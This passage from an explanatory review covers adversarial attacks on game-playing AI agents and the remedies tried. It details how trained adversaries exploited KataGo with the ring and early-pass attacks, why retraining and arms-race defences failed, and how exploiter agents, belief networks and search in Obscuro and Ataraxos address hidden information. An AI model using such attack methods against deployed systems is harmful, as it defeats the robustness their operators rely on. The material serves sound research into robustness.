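Unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough to win, either. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games in sumo and in the blocking game, though they won up to half in penalty kicks, where a motionless goalkeeper can still benefit from a bad shot. The trained opponents had found particular positions that made the target fail.

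Gleave and colleagues suspected that a target is easier to attack when its opponent controls more of the target's input. The attack worked much better in sumo between humanoids, where the opponent controlled 24 position values, than between four-legged robots, where it controlled 15. This is weak evidence, because humanoids are also much easier to topple. A better test would keep the body the same and vary only how much of its opponent the target could see.

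*Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (Frost, Amir and Bopardikar, 2026) describes another way that less information can help. Defenders with fixed rules tended to respond to the same attackers in the same way, and hiding different parts of the map from each defender made them spread out. In a simulated street network with 200 locations, this reduced the expected number of flags lost from two to none. The result may not apply to learned policies, because the defenders' rules were hand-written and the attackers had a limited list of strategies. It also depends on the defenders' own side choosing what to hide, whereas an opponent would hide whatever the defenders most needed to see.

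### What Go shows about hidden information

Hidden information is an obvious possible explanation when people beat a strong agent in Dota 2. Go is a useful control case because both players see the whole board. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an opponent in games against the frozen program, and they could feed positions to a copy of its network and observe the outputs.

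The first attack got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. This attack won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers stopped it by adding a rule that limited when KataGo could pass. They then trained a second attack, which got KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then captured it. Training this attack took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

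| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games won by the ring attack | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| none beyond the current one | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo was already far better than the best human players when it searched 4,096 positions per move. Searching more positions helped, but it still lost most of the games at 10 million per move. With only 50 games at that level, its true loss rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. KataGo often predicted that it was over 99% likely to win until just before it lost the ring.

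The attacking program was weak at Go and lost to human amateurs, but people could learn its method. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied its games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time, without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Others later used the method against several more Go programs. Retraining did not remove the weakness. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a new version of the attack won 56% of games against a retrained KataGo that examined 65,536 positions per move.

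KataGo misjudged a position it could see in full, since its input described every stone on the board. An exploitable agent in a game with fog may have the same kind of weakness, so a loss in such a game is not by itself evidence that the fog caused it. This fits the Arena, where OpenAI Five also responded badly to attacks on buildings it could see.

The Go results do not show that fog is harmless, though. To measure its effect, researchers would need to train two similar agents, one with fog and one without, and give attackers the same amount of time against each. Lifting the fog for an already trained agent such as OpenAI Five would not work, because a fully visible map would itself be an unfamiliar observation.

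### Familiar observations and new odds

Fog matters most directly when an opponent changes what is likely to be behind it. Suppose that killing a creep beside a forest earns OpenAI Five 0.4 points and that dying in an ambush there costs 1. If its copies waited in the forest in 2% of similar situations, going there was worth

0.98 × 0.4 − 0.02 × 1 ≈ 0.37 points

If a human team waits there 40% of the time, the same decision is worth

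0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.16 points

The break-even point is an ambush rate of about 29%. The agent's observation is the same at any rate, so it can discover a change in the rate only from what happens afterwards, and only if it has learned to adjust during a match.

The food-collecting agents offer some evidence on how well predictions carry over to new opponents. Petran and Edelkamp tested them against an opponent that was not used to train the policy. It collected food like the training opponent but chose its targets differently. With the scattered food and thick fog, the agent with predictions still collected 0.31 more pieces than the one without, but this advantage varied by as much between training runs. The prediction network's early training had also included this type of opponent, so the test was easier than one against a completely new strategy.

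Another opponent could see the whole map and tried to reach whatever food the agent was about to collect. Against this opponent, the advantage shrank to 0.12 pieces, less than the variation between runs. Predicting the opponent's destination helped little because the opponent's plans depended on the agent's own. Human players who study an agent to ambush it are more like this opponent than one that only collects food.

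Opponents can also manipulate a player's beliefs. In *Strategic Concealment of Environment Representations in Competitive Games* (2025), a defender watches an attacker's path to decide which barrier to put up. There are two types of attacker, and one knows the terrain in more detail. In equilibrium, the better-informed type imitates the other about 36% of the time at a crucial point, so the defender cannot tell them apart and may choose the wrong barrier. *Deceptive Planning Exploiting Inattention Blindness* (2025) studies a defender who cannot use all its sensors at once. An attacker who knows what the defender expects can make sideways moves early in the game, when a defender with full information would have time to respond.

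Reinforcement learning can produce similar behaviour without anyone programming it. *InfoChess* (2026) describes a game in which each player tries to locate the opponent's king while hiding their own. The trained agent beat all the hand-written ones, and late in the game its moves increasingly differed from what a model of its king's likely location predicted. These games are all small and artificial, so they show that such manipulation can work, but not how often it would succeed in a match as complicated as Dota 2.

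### What carries over to OpenAI Five

No one seems to have published a test that removed or falsified OpenAI Five's ward inputs. The Arena matches cannot substitute for such a test, because the players could not edit the agent's input.

Like the attacked robots and KataGo, OpenAI Five trained through self-play and then played with a frozen policy, so there was good reason to expect that a search for weaknesses would find some. The exact form of the robot attack is less likely to carry over, because a Dota 2 team can usually recover from a hero's brief mistake, while a humanoid that makes one bad movement can fall and lose at once. The known successful strategy in the Arena also required skilled players, whereas the robot blocker won by lying on the ground.

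The results on missing inputs suggest testing the wards by blanking OpenAI Five's ward slots. This would be cleaner than blanking the food-collecting agents' map, because zeros in a ward slot mean that there is no ward, and the policy had seen them constantly. But the minimap would still show the area around the ward as visible, and any enemies there would still appear in the input, so the policy's observations would be slightly inconsistent.

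A second test should therefore also remove the vision the wards provide. Blanking only the slots would measure how much the policy used its knowledge of where the wards were, while removing their vision too would measure how much it gained from having them. The effect might be small in both tests, since OpenAI Five often placed its wards where they revealed little. A small effect would not show how well the policy could have used good wards, so researchers would also need to place some for it at spots chosen by professionals.

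The air hockey experiment suggests a way to test OpenAI Five's memory. Researchers could erase the memory stored in its LSTM when an enemy hero disappears into the fog, and see whether the agent walks into more ambushes over the next ten seconds. Because this would also erase everything else the agent remembered, they would have to compare the results with those from erasing its memory when all the enemies were in view.

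## Which remedies reduce the weakness, and what do they cost?

Developers can repair a missing input with fairly little effort once they know about it, but hidden facts and exploitable habits are harder to deal with. The clearest progress on these comes from board-game programs that estimate what is hidden and search through the possibilities before each move. Training against known attacks has worked less well, because new attacks have beaten the programs trained this way.

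| Weakness | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Facts missing from the input | add them through surgery | lower final skill than a fresh start |
| Situations that were rare in training | randomise the training games | developers must guess what to vary |
| Facts hidden by the rules | show them to part of the network during training | no extra information during play |
| Facts hidden by the rules | search over possible hidden states | a fast simulator and time to think |
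| Habits that opponents can exploit | train other agents to find them | most of the computing power goes to those agents |

### Adding a missing input

Suppose players discover that an agent cannot see Shrapnel. Its developers can write encoder code for the spell, but the trained network has no parameters for the new numbers, and random ones would disrupt what it has already learned. OpenAI solved this with surgery. Berner and colleagues required the new policy π̂, fed by the new encoder Ê, to act exactly as the old policy did in every game state *s*:

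π̂(Ê(s)) = π(E(s)) for every s

The condition compares game states because the two encoders produce observations of different lengths.

Suppose the first layer of the network computes y = Wx from the old inputs *x*. After surgery it also receives the new inputs *u*, and computes

y = Wx + Zu

where every weight in *Z* starts at zero. The output is the same as before, whatever *u* contains. Training can still change *Z*, because the gradient for the weight between input uⱼ and output yᵢ is uⱼ times the gradient at yᵢ. A weight starts to move once its input is nonzero and a change in yᵢ would improve the agent's results.

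This works for additions to the input, but not for every change. When OpenAI doubled the size of the LSTM, zeros would have left all the new memory units identical, so the developers used small random values instead, choosing the largest that did not noticeably lower the agent's rating. Removing an input usually changed how the agent played, so they left some obsolete inputs in the network as constants. They also had to convert every stored past version of the agent, and a faulty conversion would have permanently weakened its practice opponents.

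Adding new actions required more care. When the developers first let the policy choose when to pay to revive a dead hero immediately, it made worse choices than the script had. The rest of its strategy then adapted to games in which both sides misused the action, and its overall skill fell. They solved this by allowing the action in a small share of training games at first, then slowly raising that share to 100%.

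OpenAI trained a second agent, called Rerun, from scratch. Training took about two months and a fifth of the computing power used for OpenAI Five. Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five and was still improving when the developers stopped training it, whereas OpenAI Five had levelled off. Surgery therefore seems to have left OpenAI Five well short of what the same design could reach, although Rerun also benefited from a simpler training schedule.

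Berner and colleagues estimate that restarting training after each of about twenty major surgeries would have taken 40 months instead of ten. It makes sense to use surgery while the inputs are still changing, then train from scratch once they are settled.

Training from scratch can cause new problems. Rerun's skill fell once it began using Divine Rapier, a powerful item that falls to the ground when its owner dies, where either team can pick it up. Its skill rose again when the developers repeated the experiment without the item. OpenAI Five, which had received the item late in training, showed no such decline.

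Rerun's 98% win rate also came from games against a single opponent. Rerun was trained after the Arena had closed, so it is unknown whether the split-pushing strategy would have beaten it too.

### Practising unfamiliar situations

An agent that has all the relevant inputs may still respond badly to situations it has rarely met. OpenAI tried to prevent this by randomising the training games. Heroes started with slightly different levels, gold, armour and movement speeds, and each team received a random selection of heroes. The scripts also swapped, added or removed items, so that the agent would meet opponents with unusual equipment. However, a team with random items tends to play worse, so the agent saw unusual items mostly on weakened opponents.

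Variety of this kind can require little extra training. In a test of early training, using a pool of 80 heroes instead of 17 slowed learning by only about 20%. Berner and colleagues caution that the slowdown might grow later in training.

Randomisation can teach a skill that ordinary play would not, such as killing the monster Roshan. Early in training, the heroes were too weak to kill Roshan and learned to stay away, so they no longer tried once they were strong enough. The developers randomised Roshan's health between zero and its full value, so even a weak team sometimes won the fight and collected the reward.

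The developers had less success with lanes. At one stage the agent kept all five heroes together in one lane and fought anyone who came, giving up the gold in the other two. The developers assigned each hero to a random set of lanes and penalised it for leaving them. They later compared training with and without this rule and found that it made little difference, so a successful system may include measures that contribute little to its success. But their tests generally measured skill against other agents, so the rule could have made the agent better at handling split-pushing humans without raising its score much.

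In nadipity's question session, a user proposed the same approach for smoke, wards and invisibility, such as having the agent practise on a map where it had to get from one point to another undetected. Susan Zhang answered yes, and said the team had tried several ways of placing the agent in situations where such behaviour would be easier to learn. But Zhang's only example was Roshan's health, so the reply is not evidence that OpenAI ever built practice games for warding, or that they would have worked.

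A warding exercise could follow the Roshan approach. A hero would start next to a good ward position, carrying a ward, with enemies already approaching, so the ward would be useful within seconds. But the practice games could also mislead the agent about how common ambushes are. In the earlier forest example, entering stopped being worthwhile at an ambush rate of about 29%. If half the practice games contained an ambush, the agent would learn to avoid forests that are nearly always safe in real matches. Lanier and colleagues' extra input, which marks games that start from the middle, would reduce this problem.

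### Using hidden facts during training

During training, the game engine has a complete record of what is behind the fog. Developers can give that record to the value network, the part of a policy-gradient agent that predicts future reward, while the policy keeps its normal, restricted view. This doesn't give the agent an unfair advantage, because it needs the value network only while it is learning.

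Suppose a hero places a ward in the top lane while unseen enemies close in on a teammate in the bottom lane. A value network limited to the team's own view doesn't account for the attack, so its prediction drops when the teammate dies a few seconds later, and training partly penalizes the ward placement because it came shortly before. If the network also receives the enemies' positions, its prediction is already lower before the hero places the ward. The death then changes the prediction little, and training doesn't penalize the ward placement for it. Over millions of games such errors average out in either case, but the agent learns faster when there are fewer of them.

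AlphaStar's value network received the opponent's observations during training. Vinyals and colleagues tested the effect by training agents against a fixed set of opponents, on one map with one pairing of races. The average win rate was 82% when the value network had the opponent's observations and 22% when it did not. This is a very large gain, and it requires no extra computation during play. However, the test measured how well the agents learned to beat known opponents, so it is weak evidence of how they would handle new ones.

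OpenAI Five's value network received only its own team's observations, and Berner and colleagues call adding the other team's a promising direction for Dota 2. This would have suited warding particularly well, because a ward's benefit is small on average and hard to separate from the effects of unrelated events. Self-play already produces both teams' observations, so the extra data would have been readily available.

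This remedy improves learning but doesn't give the finished policy any more information, so the agent still has to estimate what is in the fog to act well. One way is to train a network to predict the opponent from what the agent can see, using the game engine's record as the correct answer. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* adds opponent modelling to AlphaStar's method to make agents respond better to what an opponent is doing during the match. Such predictions also helped the food-collecting agents in Petran and Edelkamp's experiments, but they helped less against an opponent who reacted to the agent's plans.

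### Obscuro: searching through the fog

A chess program looks ahead by trying moves on a copy of the board. When some information is hidden, the program cannot make an exact copy, and the best move may also depend on what the opponent believes. Poker programs dealt with this by working through every hand a player might hold, which is feasible with 1,326 hands but not with vastly more possibilities.

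*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) presents Obscuro, a program for Fog of War chess, where players see only the squares their own pieces can move to and win by capturing the king. Nobody announces check, so a player can lose the king to a piece they never saw.

Obscuro keeps a list of every position consistent with what it has observed, usually up to a million. On each turn it goes through five steps:

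1. It picks a few hundred of these positions at random and adds them to the game tree left over from its previous turn. It removes positions that are too remote to matter. If Obscuro plays White, it drops a position when White knows that Black knows that White has ruled it out.
2. It calculates an approximate equilibrium for this smaller game, with strategies for both players.
3. It extends the tree where those strategies lead. One side plays its current strategy while the other also tries alternatives, and the two swap roles each time. Stockfish, a strong program for ordinary chess, estimates how good each new position is.
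4. It repeats the second and third steps until its time runs out.
5. It chooses among at most three of the most probable moves, and randomises only when the calculation suggests that doing so is safe.

The first step makes the search possible by ignoring the deeper layers of what each player knows about the other's knowledge. Reasoning through every layer could require a program to consider 10¹⁸ positions. Obscuro still keeps positions that Black might think possible, even if White knows they are false. This lets it bluff, which would be pointless if it assumed that Black was fully informed. The shortcut has no general guarantee, since a discarded position could occasionally affect which move is right.

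Obscuro won 97 of 100 completed games against players with a wide range of ratings. It then beat the top-ranked player 16–4 in a match held over two days, which let the player study the first ten games overnight. Obscuro ran on ordinary consumer hardware. Even at a sixteenth of a second per move, doubling its time won it only 56% of games against a version with half the time. Doubling from eight seconds won it 52%.

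Obscuro scored 82% against a version of itself that used a simple hand-written evaluation instead of Stockfish's, so a good deal of its strength comes from decades of work on ordinary chess. It also scored 70% against a version that randomised more freely among its moves. But that opponent learned nothing between games, and a person who studied Obscuro for months might benefit from its greater predictability.

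### Ataraxos: learning what is probably hidden

In Stratego, two players secretly arrange 40 pieces each and try to capture the other's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it fights, and there are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, too many to list the way Obscuro lists chess positions. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that learns which arrangements are likely.

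Ataraxos first trains through self-play, with one network arranging the pieces and another moving them. Hidden information can cause strategies to go in circles during self-play, so training starts with large updates and a strong pull toward random play, then reduces both together. When the researchers reduced the pull too fast, the network improved quickly at first, but its play then became predictable and often easy to exploit. Afterwards, a third network, the belief network, trains on the finished agent's games to predict the opponent's hidden pieces, one at a time, from what a player can see.

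Before each move in a match, Ataraxos does the following:

1. The belief network generates possible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces, with likely ones appearing more often.
2. For each candidate move, the program plays on from these arrangements for up to 40 moves, using its own network for both players.
3. It averages the network's predictions for the positions it reaches. This gives each candidate move *a* a value Q(a).
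4. It adjusts the network's probabilities toward moves with higher values and draws its move from the result.

The fourth step is a single update of the kind used in training, applied only to the current decision. It maximises the average value minus two penalties, one for moving away from the network's policy π and one for moving away from a nearly random policy ρ. If α and β are the sizes of the penalties, the new probabilities are

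π′(a) ∝ [π(a)^α × ρ(a)^β × e^Q(a)]^(1/(α + β))

In its matches Ataraxos used α = 0.02 and β = 0.002. If two moves start out equally likely under both policies and the search values one of them 0.02 higher, their new probabilities have a ratio of e^(0.02/0.022) ≈ 2.5. The program then picks the better move about 71% of the time and the other 29%, so it remains hard to predict.

Sokota and colleagues tested what each part contributes. The ratings below use the Elo scale, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

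| Version | Rating |
|---|---|
| Network alone, without search | 2,095 |
| Full search | 2,218 |
| Search that assumes a randomly playing opponent when guessing pieces | 2,148 |
| Search without the penalty for leaving the network's policy | 1,733 |

The program lost more than half the benefit of search when it stopped using learned beliefs, though these ratings are quite uncertain. In the last row, without the penalty, the search found moves that worked very well against the network's own style of play but failed against any other opponent. An agent can therefore get much worse by searching harder against a copy of itself, just as it can by training only against copies.

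Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history. The researchers told him that the program would not adapt, spread the games over three weeks, and paid him a bonus for every win or draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew four and lost one. Its final training runs cost less than $8,000. DeepMind's earlier program, DeepNash, cost an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million to train and lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met at the 2023 world championship.

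A 2026 revision of the paper extended the design to three more games. In Barrage Stratego, a faster version with eight pieces a side, the network alone beat the top-ranked player, again Niemeijer, by 26 wins to 21 with three draws. In a second series, with search added, it won 31 games, lost 14 and drew five, although Niemeijer had already had 50 games to study its play. The same techniques set records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and beat the best earlier programs at the Chinese card game *dou dizhu*.

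These matches are the best evidence so far that a fixed strategy can withstand skilled people who know it is fixed and have a reason to look for flaws. But they were a much smaller search for flaws than the Arena, and none of the opponents was a trained program. KataGo also looked unbeatable to people until researchers trained a program to attack it.

The belief network learns to estimate hidden pieces from games between copies of Ataraxos, so its estimates will be wrong if a human arranges pieces in a way the copies never would. The researchers randomly switched off parts of the network during training to help it cope with unfamiliar positions. This may make its errors less extreme, but it cannot supply the true odds for a particular opponent.

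Neither program's method would transfer directly to Dota 2. A thousand continuations of 40 steps each would cover about an hour and a half of play, but OpenAI Five had only 0.13 seconds for each decision, and OpenAI's training machines ran the game at half its normal speed. Search might be practical for choices that allow more time, such as which part of the map to ward next, if developers had a much faster approximate model of the game.

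### Training opponents to find flaws

OpenAI Five met only current and past versions of itself in training. AlphaStar's developers instead built a league in which some agents existed to expose the weaknesses of others. It had three kinds of member:

- Main agents, one for each race, were the ones that would eventually play people.
- Main exploiters trained against the current main agents to find ways of beating them.
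- League exploiters trained against everyone in the league, to find strategies that no member could handle.

The exploiters did not need to be good all-round players. The training program periodically saved a copy of each one as a permanent opponent. It often then reset the original to an early version that imitated human players, so that the exploiter would look for something new.

Main agents played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against past members of the league. The remaining 15% went to past exploiters and to old opponents they had forgotten how to beat. For the games against past members, the chance of meeting a given opponent was proportional to

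f(x) = (1 − x)^p

where *x* is the agent's win rate against that opponent and *p* controls how strongly the league favours difficult ones. Take *p* = 2 and three opponents that the agent beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. Their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so the hardest opponent gets 71% of the games and the easiest about 1%. A rare but effective trick therefore gets plenty of attention, whereas choosing opponents equally would bury it among easy wins.

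In a smaller experiment, Vinyals and colleagues found that adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824. But ratings alone can mislead, because an agent can keep a good rating while forgetting how to beat opponents it used to defeat. Pure self-play reached 1,519, almost as high as a mixture of self-play and games against past agents, yet its lowest win rate against any past version averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for the mixture.

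The league needed a lot of computing power to train its twelve agents, each of which ran on 32 specialised chips for 44 days. Nine of the agents were exploiters, so three quarters of that power went to agents that would never play in public. The league also relied on human games, which gave the exploiters a varied set of strategies to start from. In the smaller experiment, an agent trained without human data rated only 149, below StarCraft's easiest built-in opponent. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* tries to make the exploiters more effective by giving each a specific goal.

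An exploiter might have discovered split-pushing against OpenAI Five before the public did, but this is far from certain. Its five heroes would have had to learn to spread out, avoid fights and attack buildings at the right moments, and OpenAI used no human games that could have shown the exploiter how to begin.

### Why patched Go programs kept losing

Go is a stricter test of whether training against attacks makes an agent safe, because both players see everything and researchers can train as many attackers as their budget allows. After researchers discovered the ring attack on KataGo, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* tested three defences, each against attackers trained specifically to beat the defended program.

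KataGo's developer had already tried the simplest defence, starting a small share of its practice games from positions typical of the attack. The retrained program never lost to the original attacker. But when the researchers trained that attacker further, using 8% as much computing power as the defence, it won 92% of games with only a slight change of strategy. Another attacker found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason and then could not take a stone back because of a rule against repeating positions.

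The second defence was an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, the program trained until it could reliably beat the latest attacker, and then the attacker trained to beat the new program. For the third defence, the researchers replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer to test whether the old design had caused the blindness to large rings. The old network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, while a transformer can relate distant points directly.

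| Defence | New attacker's win rate | Positions the defender examined per move |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from known attack positions | 91%, with the two-stone trick | 512 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% | 512 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, another attacker | 42% | 65,536 |
| Transformer network | 78% | 65,536 |

The attacker that won 81% of games in the second row won only 4% when the defender examined 4,096 positions per move, so the arms race made the program considerably harder to beat with little computation. Yet most of the successful attacks were still variations on the ring. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against, but the programs evidently learned each one separately instead of learning the general idea.

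The computing requirements also favoured the attacker. Finding new attacks in the arms race took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. Defending against any one known attack takes little computing power, so a large enough collection of attacks might eventually cover the whole family, but somebody has to find them first. This suggests that training OpenAI Five against the Arena's winning strategy would probably have stopped that exact strategy, but would have been much less certain to stop a version with different heroes or a different order of attacks.

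### What adaptation between games would add

A frozen policy can adjust within a match if it has learned to use its memory to recognise how an opponent plays, but it loses that information when the next match begins. In nadipity's session, the developers listed learning from game to game as one of the advantages people had over OpenAI Five.

Adding the Arena games to normal training would hardly have helped. David Farhi explained that they would have little influence among millions of games between bots. At the time of the session, all the Arena play amounted to less than one iteration of training, or about a minute's worth. To learn from ten defeats, a system has to give those games far more weight than ordinary training does. Libratus did something similar by using the professionals' bets to select which gaps to repair overnight.

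Adaptation can also create a new weakness, as the earlier game with one ward shows. A defender who always wards route A loses 1 point in every game to an attacker who always chooses B. Suppose the defender instead counts past attacks and uses the count to choose which route to ward. If it starts with a record of four attacks on A, it moves the ward to B after seven attacks there, and always attacking B stops working.

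But an attacker who knows the counting rule can predict every move of the ward. When the ward is on B, the attacker goes to A and gains 2 points, and when it is on A, the attacker goes to B and gains 1. The defender's rule keeps changing the ward's position whenever the share of attacks on A crosses 40%, so in the long run the attacker gains

0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 points a game

This is worse for the defender than never adapting. The equilibrium strategy, which wards A with 60% probability, loses only 0.2 points a game even though it never changes and the attacker knows it. Ataraxos could safely stay frozen against Niemeijer because its play was presumably much closer to an equilibrium strategy than OpenAI Five's was.

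Adaptation is therefore most useful for finding and repairing gaps, while the agent's choices stay random enough that an opponent cannot steer them. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* likewise suggests defences that update while an attacker is still searching for a weakness. Such a system would need testing after every update, since a repair can damage something else. Farhi gave a similar reason for not replacing the Arena's policy: a few more days of training would have improved it too little to justify the technical risk.
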